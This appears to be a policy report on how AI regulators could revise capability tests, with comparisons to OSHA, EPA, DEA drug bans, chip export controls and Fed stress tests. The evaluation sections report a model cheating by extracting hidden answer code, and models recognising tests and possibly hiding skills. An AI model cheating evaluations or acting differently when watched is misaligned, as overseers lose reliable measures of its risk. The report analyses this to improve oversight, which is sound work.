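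METR released the new version of its test more than six months after its warning. It needed nobody's permission to change the test, so a faster legal procedure would not have shortened the delay. An agency would need staff who start on the next test well before the current one fails, and it can't yet leave that work to AI. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers found none of the evaluations useful.

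### Tests with wrong answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty automatic checks, which rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved everything properly might score only 84%. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. A law that barred models scoring above 90% could have cleared a very skilled model and stopped a weaker one that reproduced answers from its training data.

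In June 2026, Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its test of difficult mathematics, to address errors in 42% of its problems. The revision left 43 problems in the hardest tier, down from 50. The corrected tier was useful for about three months. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on it, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

No law depends on these tests of general skill, so the errors did little harm beyond misleading people about which model was better. If a test were required by law, a company could lose months of sales over a wrong answer key, and it would probably sue. If the questions were part of a binding rule, officials who found an error might have to go through rulemaking to remove it. They would do better to put the procedure for correcting errors in the rule and keep the questions outside it.

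### Scores that change with the software

Most of these tests run the model inside a harness, a program that gives it instructions and tools and manages its memory. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. If the law had set a limit of 80%, the agency's choice of harness would have determined whether the model was legal.

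ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models. For a safety limit, the higher score may be more relevant, because an attacker would use the best harness available. The token budget for each attempt raises the same problem. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, though it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. In its network attack tests, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects models would do even better with more. A regulator would therefore need one setting for tracking progress and another for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

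### Cheating, and models that recognise a test

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
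|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three robust. An agency with a limit of 40 hours would have passed the model under the first method and failed it under the other two.

The usual method makes sense for research, since a model that steals the answer has not done the task. But under a legal limit, it would make a model that cheats look less capable than an equally skilled model that doesn't, so the cheating model would be more likely to reach the market. Breaking out of a test is also a form of hacking, which an agency worried about cyberattacks would want to count. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so a developer that ran its own tests could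 change the score by rewording the instructions.

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. Models already had this ability in 2025, when Needham and colleagues published *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and the best models could tell them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognises a test might behave more safely than usual or hide a skill. METR warns that if later models misbehave less, they may only have learned to avoid detection, and that testers can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

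Car regulators faced a simpler version of this problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run cleanly during it, but on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. An AI agency could likewise compare test results with records of how a model behaves in ordinary use, but it would need a legal right to those records.

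### What a legal test must specify

A score limit means little until the agency also settles the following:

- which version of the model it tests, and whether the safeguards are on
- the harness, the tools and the budget for each attempt
- the number of attempts, and how many successes are too many
- how testers count cheating and what they do if the model recognises the test
- who may correct a faulty question, and whether earlier results then change
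- the range in which the test is reliable, and what happens to a model that goes beyond it

The number of attempts alone can change the result. Suppose the limit bars models that complete a network attack more than half the time. The early version of Mythos Preview, at 3 in 10, would pass. But if each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, an attacker has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 97% chance in ten. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the rate well. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10, so chance could explain much of the difference between the two versions.

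The last item on the list covers what happens when a test can no longer measure a model's ability. If a model solves every task, the agency knows only that its ability exceeds what the test can measure. The law could let the company release the model, make the company wait for a better test, or ask officials to judge from other evidence. Each option favours somebody, and it would be better for the legislature to choose in advance.

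The agency also needs a way to carry an old limit over to a new test. In the virology example, that meant running the new trial on last year's model, which is possible only if that model still exists. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), when the group enlarged its task set in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A statute could require developers to keep old models and let the agency run them.

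A binding rule that included all these details would be precise, but the harness and budget it specified would soon be out of date. The rule could instead require testers to use the strongest harness and largest budget that a well-funded attacker could obtain, and leave the exact settings to a protocol. Companies would then know less about what to expect and have more to argue about in court, especially how much money such an attacker has.

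### How long US rules take

Van Arsdale and Frazier report that issuing a rule takes from six months to over four years. They report that the Department of Transportation averages 1.5 years and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts its own average at 3.5 years.

Other estimates of how long rules take vary widely. In a 2009 review, the Government Accountability Office looked closely at 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Representative Edolphus Towns (2009) gave the review's results by agency in a letter to the White House: about one year for the Securities and Exchange Commission, five and a half for the EPA and seven for the FDA. The advocacy group Public Citizen found an average of about two and a half years for rules with large economic effects, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016).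 But the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* gives a median of 13 months and argues that slowness is a problem at particular agencies, such as the workplace-safety regulator.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Public Citizen measured from when a rule first appeared on the government's agenda, while the Cato Institute seems to have measured from the formal proposal, after much of the drafting. Cato also included some rules that agencies issued instantly. GAO's 16 rules are too few to give a reliable average, and the FDA's own figure is half of what GAO's sample suggests.

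A rule that replaces an AI test would affect only a handful of companies, so officials would have less to analyse than for a rule that covers every factory or farm. Van Arsdale and Frazier think minor changes to a definition might take less time than a full rule. But the companies are rich and would have a lot to lose, which could slow the process. A year and a half is a reasonable guess for the first rule, and later revisions could be quicker if the agency changed only the test.

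### How much can change in that time

If the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles at a steady rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(delay ÷ doubling time) during a delay. Estimates of the doubling time have fallen. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older figure as seven months. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks that models complete 80% of the time has doubled about every four months since late 2024. For its own hacking tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The next two models it tested were well above both trends.

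| Time to change the test | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (informal protocol) | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 6 months (fast rule) | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 18 months (Transportation average) | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| 42 months (FDA average) | 1,400-fold | 64-fold |

AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If that task length grew 23-fold before the rule took effect, it would reach about six hours. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the test could then measure one more doubling.

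An agency could try to write a test hard enough to last. Suppose the rule takes 18 months and the test must then work for another year. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow 181-fold over those 30 months. From a starting length of 16 hours, it would reach about 2,900 hours, so the agency would need tasks that take an expert nearly a year and a half of full-time work. If the doubling time were seven months, the agency would need tasks of about 310 hours, or eight working weeks. AISI has timed people on only a little over a third of its tasks and has few human times for the six longest tasks, so an agency would struggle to judge how hard such long tasks are.

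A 23-fold increase in task length over 18 months does not mean that a model becomes 23 times as dangerous, because risk also depends on who can use the model, whether its safeguards hold and how well the targets defend themselves. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, because a small increase in score may reflect a huge increase in capability or almost none. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found something similar in METR's data. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

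METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR's analysis treats human completion times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while one plausible kind of error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But even a small change in the doubling time adds up over a long delay. If a doubling time of four months is off by 10%, horizons could grow anywhere from 17-fold to 32-fold over 18 months.

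The trend may also not hold. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside AI companies, where the work is messier than a benchmark. Models succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment by Naam, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted. If the length of tasks that models can handle in real work grows that slowly, an 18-month rule would be less of a handicap.

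Other evidence suggests progress is speeding up. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the company's scores on a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. If the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete fell to two months, that length would grow 512-fold during an 18-month rulemaking, and if the doubling time rose to a year, less than threefold.

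When an agency starts to write a rule, it can't know which of these will happen. That uncertainty is a better argument for a fast way to change tests than any single figure in the table, because an agency with a fast procedure can still leave a test alone if progress slows.

### Which layers need fast revision

In the cases above, the test, its software or its scoring failed. A limit such as "no model may take over a company network without human help" would have remained usable in all of them. The model that succeeded 3 times in 10 and the one that succeeded 6 times in 10 had both done this, so both would have exceeded the limit.

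METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a limit defined in words can still be applied when a test stops working. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" level for models that can improve AI by themselves. METR had no time horizon it could trust, but it concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was below that level. But such a conclusion depends on judgement and on what the company shares. This was also an easier case, because METR thought the model was not far ahead of others. If a model were close to the limit, two competent teams might disagree, and a court would have no score to check their conclusions against.

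*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes what happens when a statute contains too much technical detail. In 1992 Congress regulated home copying of music, expecting digital tape recorders to become standard. The law's definition of digital recordings left out computer hard drives, so when MP3 players appeared, a court ruled that the law did not cover an early one. The article recommends that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text, use as few substitutes for that purpose as possible and review them often. It also accepts that substitutes can be worthwhile, because drivers find "Speed Limit 55" easier to follow than "drive safely".

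Even a well-worded limit on AI help "beyond ordinary internet search" would loosen every year, without any vote, as search engines improved. Suppose search engines add AI answers, and success in the virology trial's search-only group rises from 10% to 18%. A model that brings novices to 22% would then add 4 percentage points instead of 12, although it helps as much as before. The legislature could prevent this by keeping the comparison constant, for example by giving the search-only group no AI of any kind.

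In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure, perplexity, that might last longer than a set of tasks. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, so it does not depend on anyone writing harder questions. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal but points out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and that scores from different companies are hard to compare. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, even though the later model could do far more, so a limit based on perplexity would have treated them as nearly the same.

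The principle may last for decades, and a limit stated as an amount of help or harm may last for years if the baseline for comparison stays fixed. A legislature or an ordinary rule can set both. The test, the harness and the scoring need revision within months, which is faster than any estimate of average rulemaking time. Defenders of statutory limits can accept this division if each change comes with a published comparison of the old and new tests.

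### What would settle the point

CAISI and UK AISI could publish a record of how long their tests last, listing when each test was first used, when a model first reached the top score or a tester found a serious error, and when a replacement was ready. An ordinary rule would be fast enough if most tests lasted two or three years, but an agency would need interim rules or protocols if they lasted six months. The record would also show whether the law or the science was causing the delay.

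An experiment could check whether a limit defined in words stays the same when the test changes. Two teams would each design a test for the same limit, working independently, and use it to decide which of the same ten models exceeded the limit. Some of the models would be close to it. If the teams agreed on nine or ten models, legislators could let an agency choose the test without losing much control. If they agreed on only six, whoever chose the test would in practice be setting the limit.

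## How other agencies have used a power to update technical limits

Some agencies update their rules much faster than others, which average rulemaking times don't show. The US workplace-safety regulator still enforces chemical limits from 1971, while the Federal Reserve gives large banks a new test every year. In both cases Congress set a goal and left the numbers to officials. It did the same for air pollution, newly invented drugs and exports of AI chips, where agencies have also changed their limits at very different speeds.

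### Workplace chemicals

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 calls for toxic substance limits that protect workers' health as far as feasible. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) may set or change the limit for any substance. For the first two years, Congress let OSHA adopt existing standards without the usual procedure, and in 1971 it adopted limits for about 400 chemicals. Most of these limits came from a list that an association of industrial hygienists published in 1968.

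The association has kept revising its list, but OSHA has to justify each change to its own list. In 1980 the Supreme Court set aside a stricter limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, because OSHA had not first shown that the old limit left workers at significant risk. OSHA did not issue a replacement until 1987.

In 1989 OSHA tried to update its exposure limits with a single rule that tightened the limits for 212 substances and set limits for 164 others for the first time. Companies sued, and so did unions, which thought some of the limits were too weak. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that the risk was significant and the new limit was feasible. The 1971 limits came back, and most still apply. OSHA acknowledges that many of them are out of date and publishes stricter limits from other bodies for employers to consider.

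The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years and nine months on average to issue a safety or health standard. The fastest of the 58 standards it examined took 15 months and the slowest took 19 years. At the average pace, OSHA would need about 290 years to redo the 376 limits in the 1989 rule as separate standards, even if it always worked on ten at once.

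An AI agency would cover only a few dangers, so it would not face this backlog. But it could find OSHA's burden of proof even harder to meet. OSHA can compare illness among workers with different exposures, while an AI agency has no record of mass-casualty attacks to estimate a risk from. If a court demanded proof that models just above a limit pose a significant risk, the agency might never be able to update anything. A statute could instead require proof that the new test measures the danger better than the old one.

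### Air quality standards

The EPA must also explain its limits in rules that courts review, but it has changed them more often. Under the Clean Air Act's health standard, it may change what it measures, the permitted amount, and the period over which it averages readings.

The EPA still has a poor record on the five-year reviews. It changed its ozone limit in 1979, 1997, 2008 and 2015, and completed a review in 1993 that kept the existing limit. Its record on lead is worse. It set a limit in 1978 and did not change it for 30 years. A Missouri environmental group sued in 2004 over the overdue review and won a court order with a timetable, and the agency cut the limit by 90% in 2008.

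The EPA still ran late, but the deadline gave outsiders a simple case to bring, because a judge can easily see that five years have passed. Groups have also sued OSHA over delays, but where the law sets no date, they must convince a court that the delay is unreasonable.

Delay in updating an AI test would probably do more harm than delay in updating an air standard, because new models may make a test obsolete within months, while lead's toxicity stays the same. An AI limit would also take effect faster. A new air standard does not bind factories directly, because the EPA must first identify the areas that exceed it and states must then write plans to clean them up. A company whose model failed a new AI test could lose sales immediately, so the agency would have less time to correct a mistake.

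### Temporary bans on new drugs

Underground chemists can change a banned drug slightly and sell the new molecule legally until the government lists it. The ordinary listing procedure includes a scientific evaluation by the health department and an opportunity for a formal hearing. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General ban a substance temporarily if this was necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety".

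The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) uses this power on the Attorney General's behalf. It must give 30 days' notice, but it has to consider only three of the usual eight factors, all about abuse and the risk to public health. A temporary ban originally lasted one year and could be extended by six months. It now lasts two years and can be extended by one year.

The statute bars lawsuits against a temporary ban. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court accepted this partly because defendants could still challenge the ban in court if the government prosecuted them.

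Agencies can use this power quickly. On 29 December 2017 the DEA gave notice that it would ban a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl, and it issued the ban 39 days later. Earlier bans on single molecules had often failed to keep up with new variants. In March 2011, for example, the agency banned five synthetic versions of the active ingredient in cannabis, and sellers moved on to others.

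Banning a class made that kind of evasion harder, but it also covered chemicals that nobody had tested. Researchers objected that some might be harmless or even useful for treating overdoses. The ban was due to expire in 2020, and Congress extended it repeatedly before making it permanent in July 2025. The notice period has also proved useful. In 2016 the DEA said it would temporarily ban the active ingredients of kratom, a plant that some people take for pain, but it backed down after protests from users and members of Congress.

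A temporary power of this kind would suit an AI agency that discovered a dangerous capability no existing test covered. However, the DEA usually acts after people have started taking a drug, when it has seizures of the drug, hospital visits and deaths as evidence. Under an AI law, the agency would try to act before a model's release. The DEA can also identify a molecule exactly, while an AI agency would have to decide whether a modified model was still the model it had restricted.

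### Export limits on AI chips

Export limits on AI chips are the closest precedent, because a few technology companies had strong reasons to design chips that avoided them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports on national security and foreign policy grounds. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can choose the performance measure, the threshold and the destinations covered.

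In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chip sales to China. A chip needed a licence if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and perform at least 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. The rule did not cover chips that fell below either threshold.

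Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds. A month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, which a spokesperson said met the government's "clear test", according to Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia Skirts U.S. Export Controls to China with Alternative Chip*. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that Nvidia had cut the speed of the connection to 400 gigabytes a second and left the other main specifications almost unchanged. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* put shipments to China of the A800 and a similar chip, the H800, in the hundreds of thousands.

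The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in 2023, a year after the first rule. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS had learned that some unrestricted chips were nearly as good as restricted ones for training AI models. The new rule stopped using connection speed and instead used total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 and the A800 both perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so both have a TPP of 4,992. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 now needed a full licence for export to China.

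A buyer could still have linked many weaker chips together. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a much lower TPP limit would have dealt with this but would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued models. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, as a rough measure of how advanced a chip is. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needs a full licence if its density is at least 5.92. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. These chips need only advance notice to BIS, which can object.

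Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) interpreted the revision as a signal to chip designers not to develop powerful products for China, because the government would update the rules to cover them. Nvidia still developed the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, when it notified Nvidia directly instead of changing the published thresholds. Three months later it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences.

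AI developers would probably aim just below a limit too. If the limit on help to novices is 10 percentage points, a developer might adjust its model until the result is 9.5. That would be compliance if the test measured the danger well, because the public would get the protection the law promised. But the developer would be evading the limit if its model had become worse only at the tasks in the test, as the A800 was slower only at the one thing BIS had chosen to measure.

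BIS can move quickly because the statute exempts export controls from notice and comment and from the usual court review. The U.S. Code's *Title 50* instead requires the President to notify two congressional committees before the regulations change. A company could probably still challenge a rule in court as unconstitutional or beyond the statute. BIS defends the exemption on the grounds that a six-month delay in the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

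The Bureau of Industry and Security then issued more interim rules. It revised and clarified the 2023 rules in spring 2024. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) refined the chip controls again that December, and *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for chip manufacturers in January 2025.

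The first rule also contained a basic technical mistake, because its formula for a chip's performance could be read in more than one way. Several of the 43 public comments on the rule pointed this out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed and wrote a clearer formula, but by then exporters had worked with the unclear one for a year. An AI agency in a hurry could make the same mistake by setting a limit without specifying the test harness or the number of attempts.

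One of those comments warned that Chinese companies could rent computing power in other countries instead of buying chips. BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern, and CSET expected it to deal with remote access in the coming year. BIS did not issue a rule specifically to close this gap until November 2026, three years after its reply.

The new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that provides companies based in China and certain other countries with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is roughly the output of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule takes effect on publication, the public has 60 days to comment, and data centres that already serve such companies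 have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence.

This delay happened despite the exemption from notice and comment. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests two causes. Parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule, and BIS had supported a bill to give it clearer authority over remote access, which did not become law. WilmerHale still doubts that the existing statute covers everything in the rule. An AI agency could face a similar delay if its statute let it update a test quickly but left unclear whether it could regulate a new way of using models.

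The comparison with chips also has limits. Engineers can calculate a chip's TPP from its design, but nobody can calculate a model's ability to help a novice make a weapon. Courts give the government more freedom over exports than over what companies sell at home. Congress could exempt domestic AI tests from the usual court review, but companies would oppose that much more strongly.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

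The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Federal Reserve to test every year whether large banks have enough capital to absorb losses in a bad economy. The Fed designs a new hypothetical recession each year and uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses. Congress set the purpose of the test but left the scenarios and the models to the Fed.

In the 2026 scenario, house prices fell by 30% and unemployment reached 10%. The 32 banks lost more than $708 billion on loans, but all stayed above the minimum, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

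Since 2020, the Fed has used the test to set part of each bank's capital requirement. If a bank's capital ratio falls by 4 percentage points in the test, the bank must hold at least 4 points more than the minimum. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, each point equals $10 billion in capital.

The Fed can change the test every year because it already knows the banks well. They send it detailed data throughout the year, and its examiners work continuously with the largest ones. The annual cycle also makes change the default, since the Fed has to write a new scenario to hold the next test, while OSHA can leave an old limit in place by taking no action.

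In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) applies this kind of regulation to the models AI companies use internally. Mehta proposes replacing a single pass mark with a sliding scale, on which riskier and less thoroughly tested models need stronger controls, much as banks with riskier assets need more capital. Hours of testing would count for more if the testers had better access. With equally independent testers, 1,000 hours through an ordinary public interface would count as 200, while 300 hours with full access to the model would count as 300. The reporting rules would be reviewed annually, with a separate procedure for emergency revisions.

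A sliding scale would give companies less reason to aim just below a limit. But Mehta describes the weights for access as placeholders, and an agency would have to justify the weights it actually used. Capital is also easier to compare than AI safeguards. A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss whatever caused it, while more hours of testing do not make a model safer unless someone fixes what the testers find.

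### Secret tests and fair notice

For years the Fed published its stress test scenarios but described its models only in general terms. It feared that a bank with the full models would move its money into assets whose losses the models underestimated, and so pass the test without becoming safer. It also worried that banks would copy its models and stop assessing risk for themselves, which would spread any error in the models through the banking system.

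Banks replied that they had no way to calculate the requirement and plan for it, or to find mistakes and correct them. In December 2024 several business groups, including the American Bankers Association, sued the Fed. They argued that the models and scenarios were in effect binding rules, so the Fed had to publish them for comment. The day before the suit, the Fed had announced that it would seek comment on major changes, and it published proposals in 2025.

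The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final versions of its stress test reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). It will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. From 2028 it will average each bank's last two results, which it expects to halve year-to-year changes in requirements. Governor Michael Barr voted against the rules and warned that the test would lose credibility and no longer effectively measure whether the largest banks have enough capital, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*.

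The reform has already had a drawback. The 2026 results of the annual test did not change any bank's capital requirement, because the Fed froze the requirements until it could use models that reflected public comments.

Averaging results across a company's models would be a bad idea for AI. Suppose a company's model raised novices' success rate by 4 percentage points last year and its new model raises it by 14. The average is 9, so the new model would pass if the limit were 10.

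Secrecy has a stronger justification in AI testing than in banking. To exploit a flaw in the Fed's models, a bank has to change its loans and investments, which takes time and which examiners may notice. A developer that obtains the test questions can train a model on the answers in days. But developers need to know what they must achieve, and outsiders need a way to find faulty questions like those in SWE-bench Verified.

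An AI agency could address most of both concerns by publishing its method and keeping most of the questions secret. It could publish the danger it is testing for, the limit, the types of task, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, with some sample questions. If a model failed, the developer's staff could inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement and challenge any errors. The agency could then retire the questions they had seen. Outside experts with security clearances could check the rest. The Fed has used a panel of academics to review its models since 2012, though the banks did not regard this as a substitute for seeing the models.

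A company can also object when an agency applies a new interpretation to past conduct. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's orders against two television networks because the Commission had not given fair notice that brief nudity or swearing could break its rules. A secret AI test that only decided whether a company could release its next model would raise a milder problem, because it would not punish the company for something it had already done.

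The remote-access rule is closer to the television case. BIS now says its 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements, such as a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. It urges companies that broke the earlier rule to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this will surprise many companies, since the 2023 rule did not expressly mention selling computing power as a service. According to WilmerHale, BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to the export regulations. A company that relied on that advice would have a good argument against a penalty. An AI agency could avoid this dispute by applying a new test only to models released after a published date, while keeping an emergency power to apply it to models already in use.

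### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

| Power | What the agency must show | Comments before a change | Court review | Expiry or review | Usual time for a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace chemicals | Significant risk and feasibility, for each substance | Required | Demanding | None | Nearly eight years on average |
| Air quality | The limit protects health with a margin of safety | Required | Full | Review every five years | Often well over five years |
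| Temporary drug bans | Imminent hazard to public safety | 30 days' notice | Mainly in a later prosecution | Expires after two years, or three if extended | Weeks or months |
| AI chip exports | A national security or foreign policy reason | Not required | Very limited | None | About a year, but three for remote access |
| Bank stress tests | A plausible severe recession | Not used for each test in the past, annual from now on | Uncertain | New scenario every year | One year |

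The burden of proof probably explains much of OSHA's slowness. The EPA also takes comments and defends its limits in court, but it does not have to prove that a limit is feasible. This suggests that an agency regulating AI should have to prove less to replace a test than to change a limit, because changing a limit means deciding how much risk the public should bear.

Exemption from notice and comment also matters, since none of the three faster agencies had to use the full procedure for each change. But the exemption allowed them to move quickly without requiring it. Under the same statute, BIS revised its performance thresholds within a year but took three years over remote access. A deadline would have put more pressure on BIS, and an expiry date even more. If an AI test lapsed after two years unless the agency renewed or replaced it, officials could not keep it by doing nothing. The statute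 would also have to specify what happens after a lapse, because otherwise a company could release a dangerous model while no test applied.

Limited court review carries more risk than the other features. It protected BIS from the kind of ruling that struck down OSHA's 1989 rule, but it leaves companies with few ways to correct an agency's mistakes. The drug law is a better model because it delays review until the government enforces the ban. AI companies would need something quicker than a criminal trial, such as a court hearing within weeks of a decision to block a model. The test would stay in force during the review.

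Continuous supervision is the hardest feature to copy. A legislature can easily write a deadline into a bill, but the Fed has spent decades building its relationship with the banks and its knowledge of their business. Without regular access to developers' models and records, an AI agency might not know that a test had failed, even if it had the legal power to replace the test in a month.

Five cases cannot show how much each feature contributes to an agency's speed, because the faster agencies had other advantages. Sellers of synthetic drugs have few allies in Congress, foreign chip buyers do not vote, and banks depend on the Fed in many other ways. AI companies are rich, popular with many users and important to the US economy. They might slow down an agency even if its statute looked as permissive as BIS's.

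### What would settle the point

The wording of an AI statute would partly determine whether an agency could update its tests as capabilities change. If the agency had to prove a significant risk for each test, take comments before adopting it and defend every detail in court, it would probably resemble OSHA. It would have a better chance of resembling the Fed if it could issue interim tests, had to review them every year and had continuous access to developers' models.

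A larger comparison could show which of these features matters most. Researchers could collect a few hundred powers to update technical limits and record, for each change, when the agency first learned that the old limit was inadequate and when the new one took effect. They could then compare agencies that face similar opposition but have different procedures. If agencies with deadlines acted much sooner than agencies whose procedures were the same except for the deadline, a deadline would help an AI agency more than another exemption would.

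The Fed's 2027 stress test will also provide evidence, because it will be the first to use models the public has had a chance to criticise. If the Fed runs the test on time and banks do not move into assets whose losses the models underestimate, an AI agency could probably take comments every year without slowing down or revealing too much of its test. If banks do exploit the models, the case for keeping AI test questions secret will be stronger.

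## Whether an agency can know enough to set the tests

The Federal Reserve can write a new stress test every year partly because its examiners already know the banks. AI agencies are starting with much less. In mid-2026 the EU unit that supervises the most advanced models had about 40 staff, and CAISI had $10 million a year from Congress.

### What an agency needs to revise a test

An agency that wanted to replace the written virology test with a controlled trial would need:

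- virologists to choose harmless tasks that call for the right skills, statisticians to design the trial, and engineers who can get the model to do its best
- computing power to run the model many times, and money to pay the participants
- the model itself before release, in versions with and without safeguards
- security clearances, and computers approved for classified information, if the test draws on secret knowledge of weapons
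- knowledge of how the company uses the model internally, since a model can cause harm before anyone outside has used it

Testing for other dangers requires different skills. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists ten technical specialisms, including AI security, auditing and forecasting. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that METR has 30 staff, even though its risk evaluations deal almost entirely with models that act on their own. If each of the five dangers in ARI's blueprint needed a team of that size, an agency would need 150 people. It might need fewer, because the teams could share engineers and software.

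In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) argues that computing power is a smaller problem than staff. Evaluators only run a model, which costs far less than training one. But the cost is still high for a body of CAISI's size. The $400,000 of computing credits that METR used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face equals 4% of CAISI's annual funding from Congress. Trials with people are also expensive. If each participant costs $2,000, a trial with two groups of 100 people costs $400,000, and one with two groups of 1,000 costs $4 million. An agency with little money would have to run small trials and accept wide confidence intervals.

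UK AISI has priority access to national supercomputers. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Act gives no clear guidance on how the AI Office should get computing power, and running the most sensitive tests on commercial cloud services could be a security risk.

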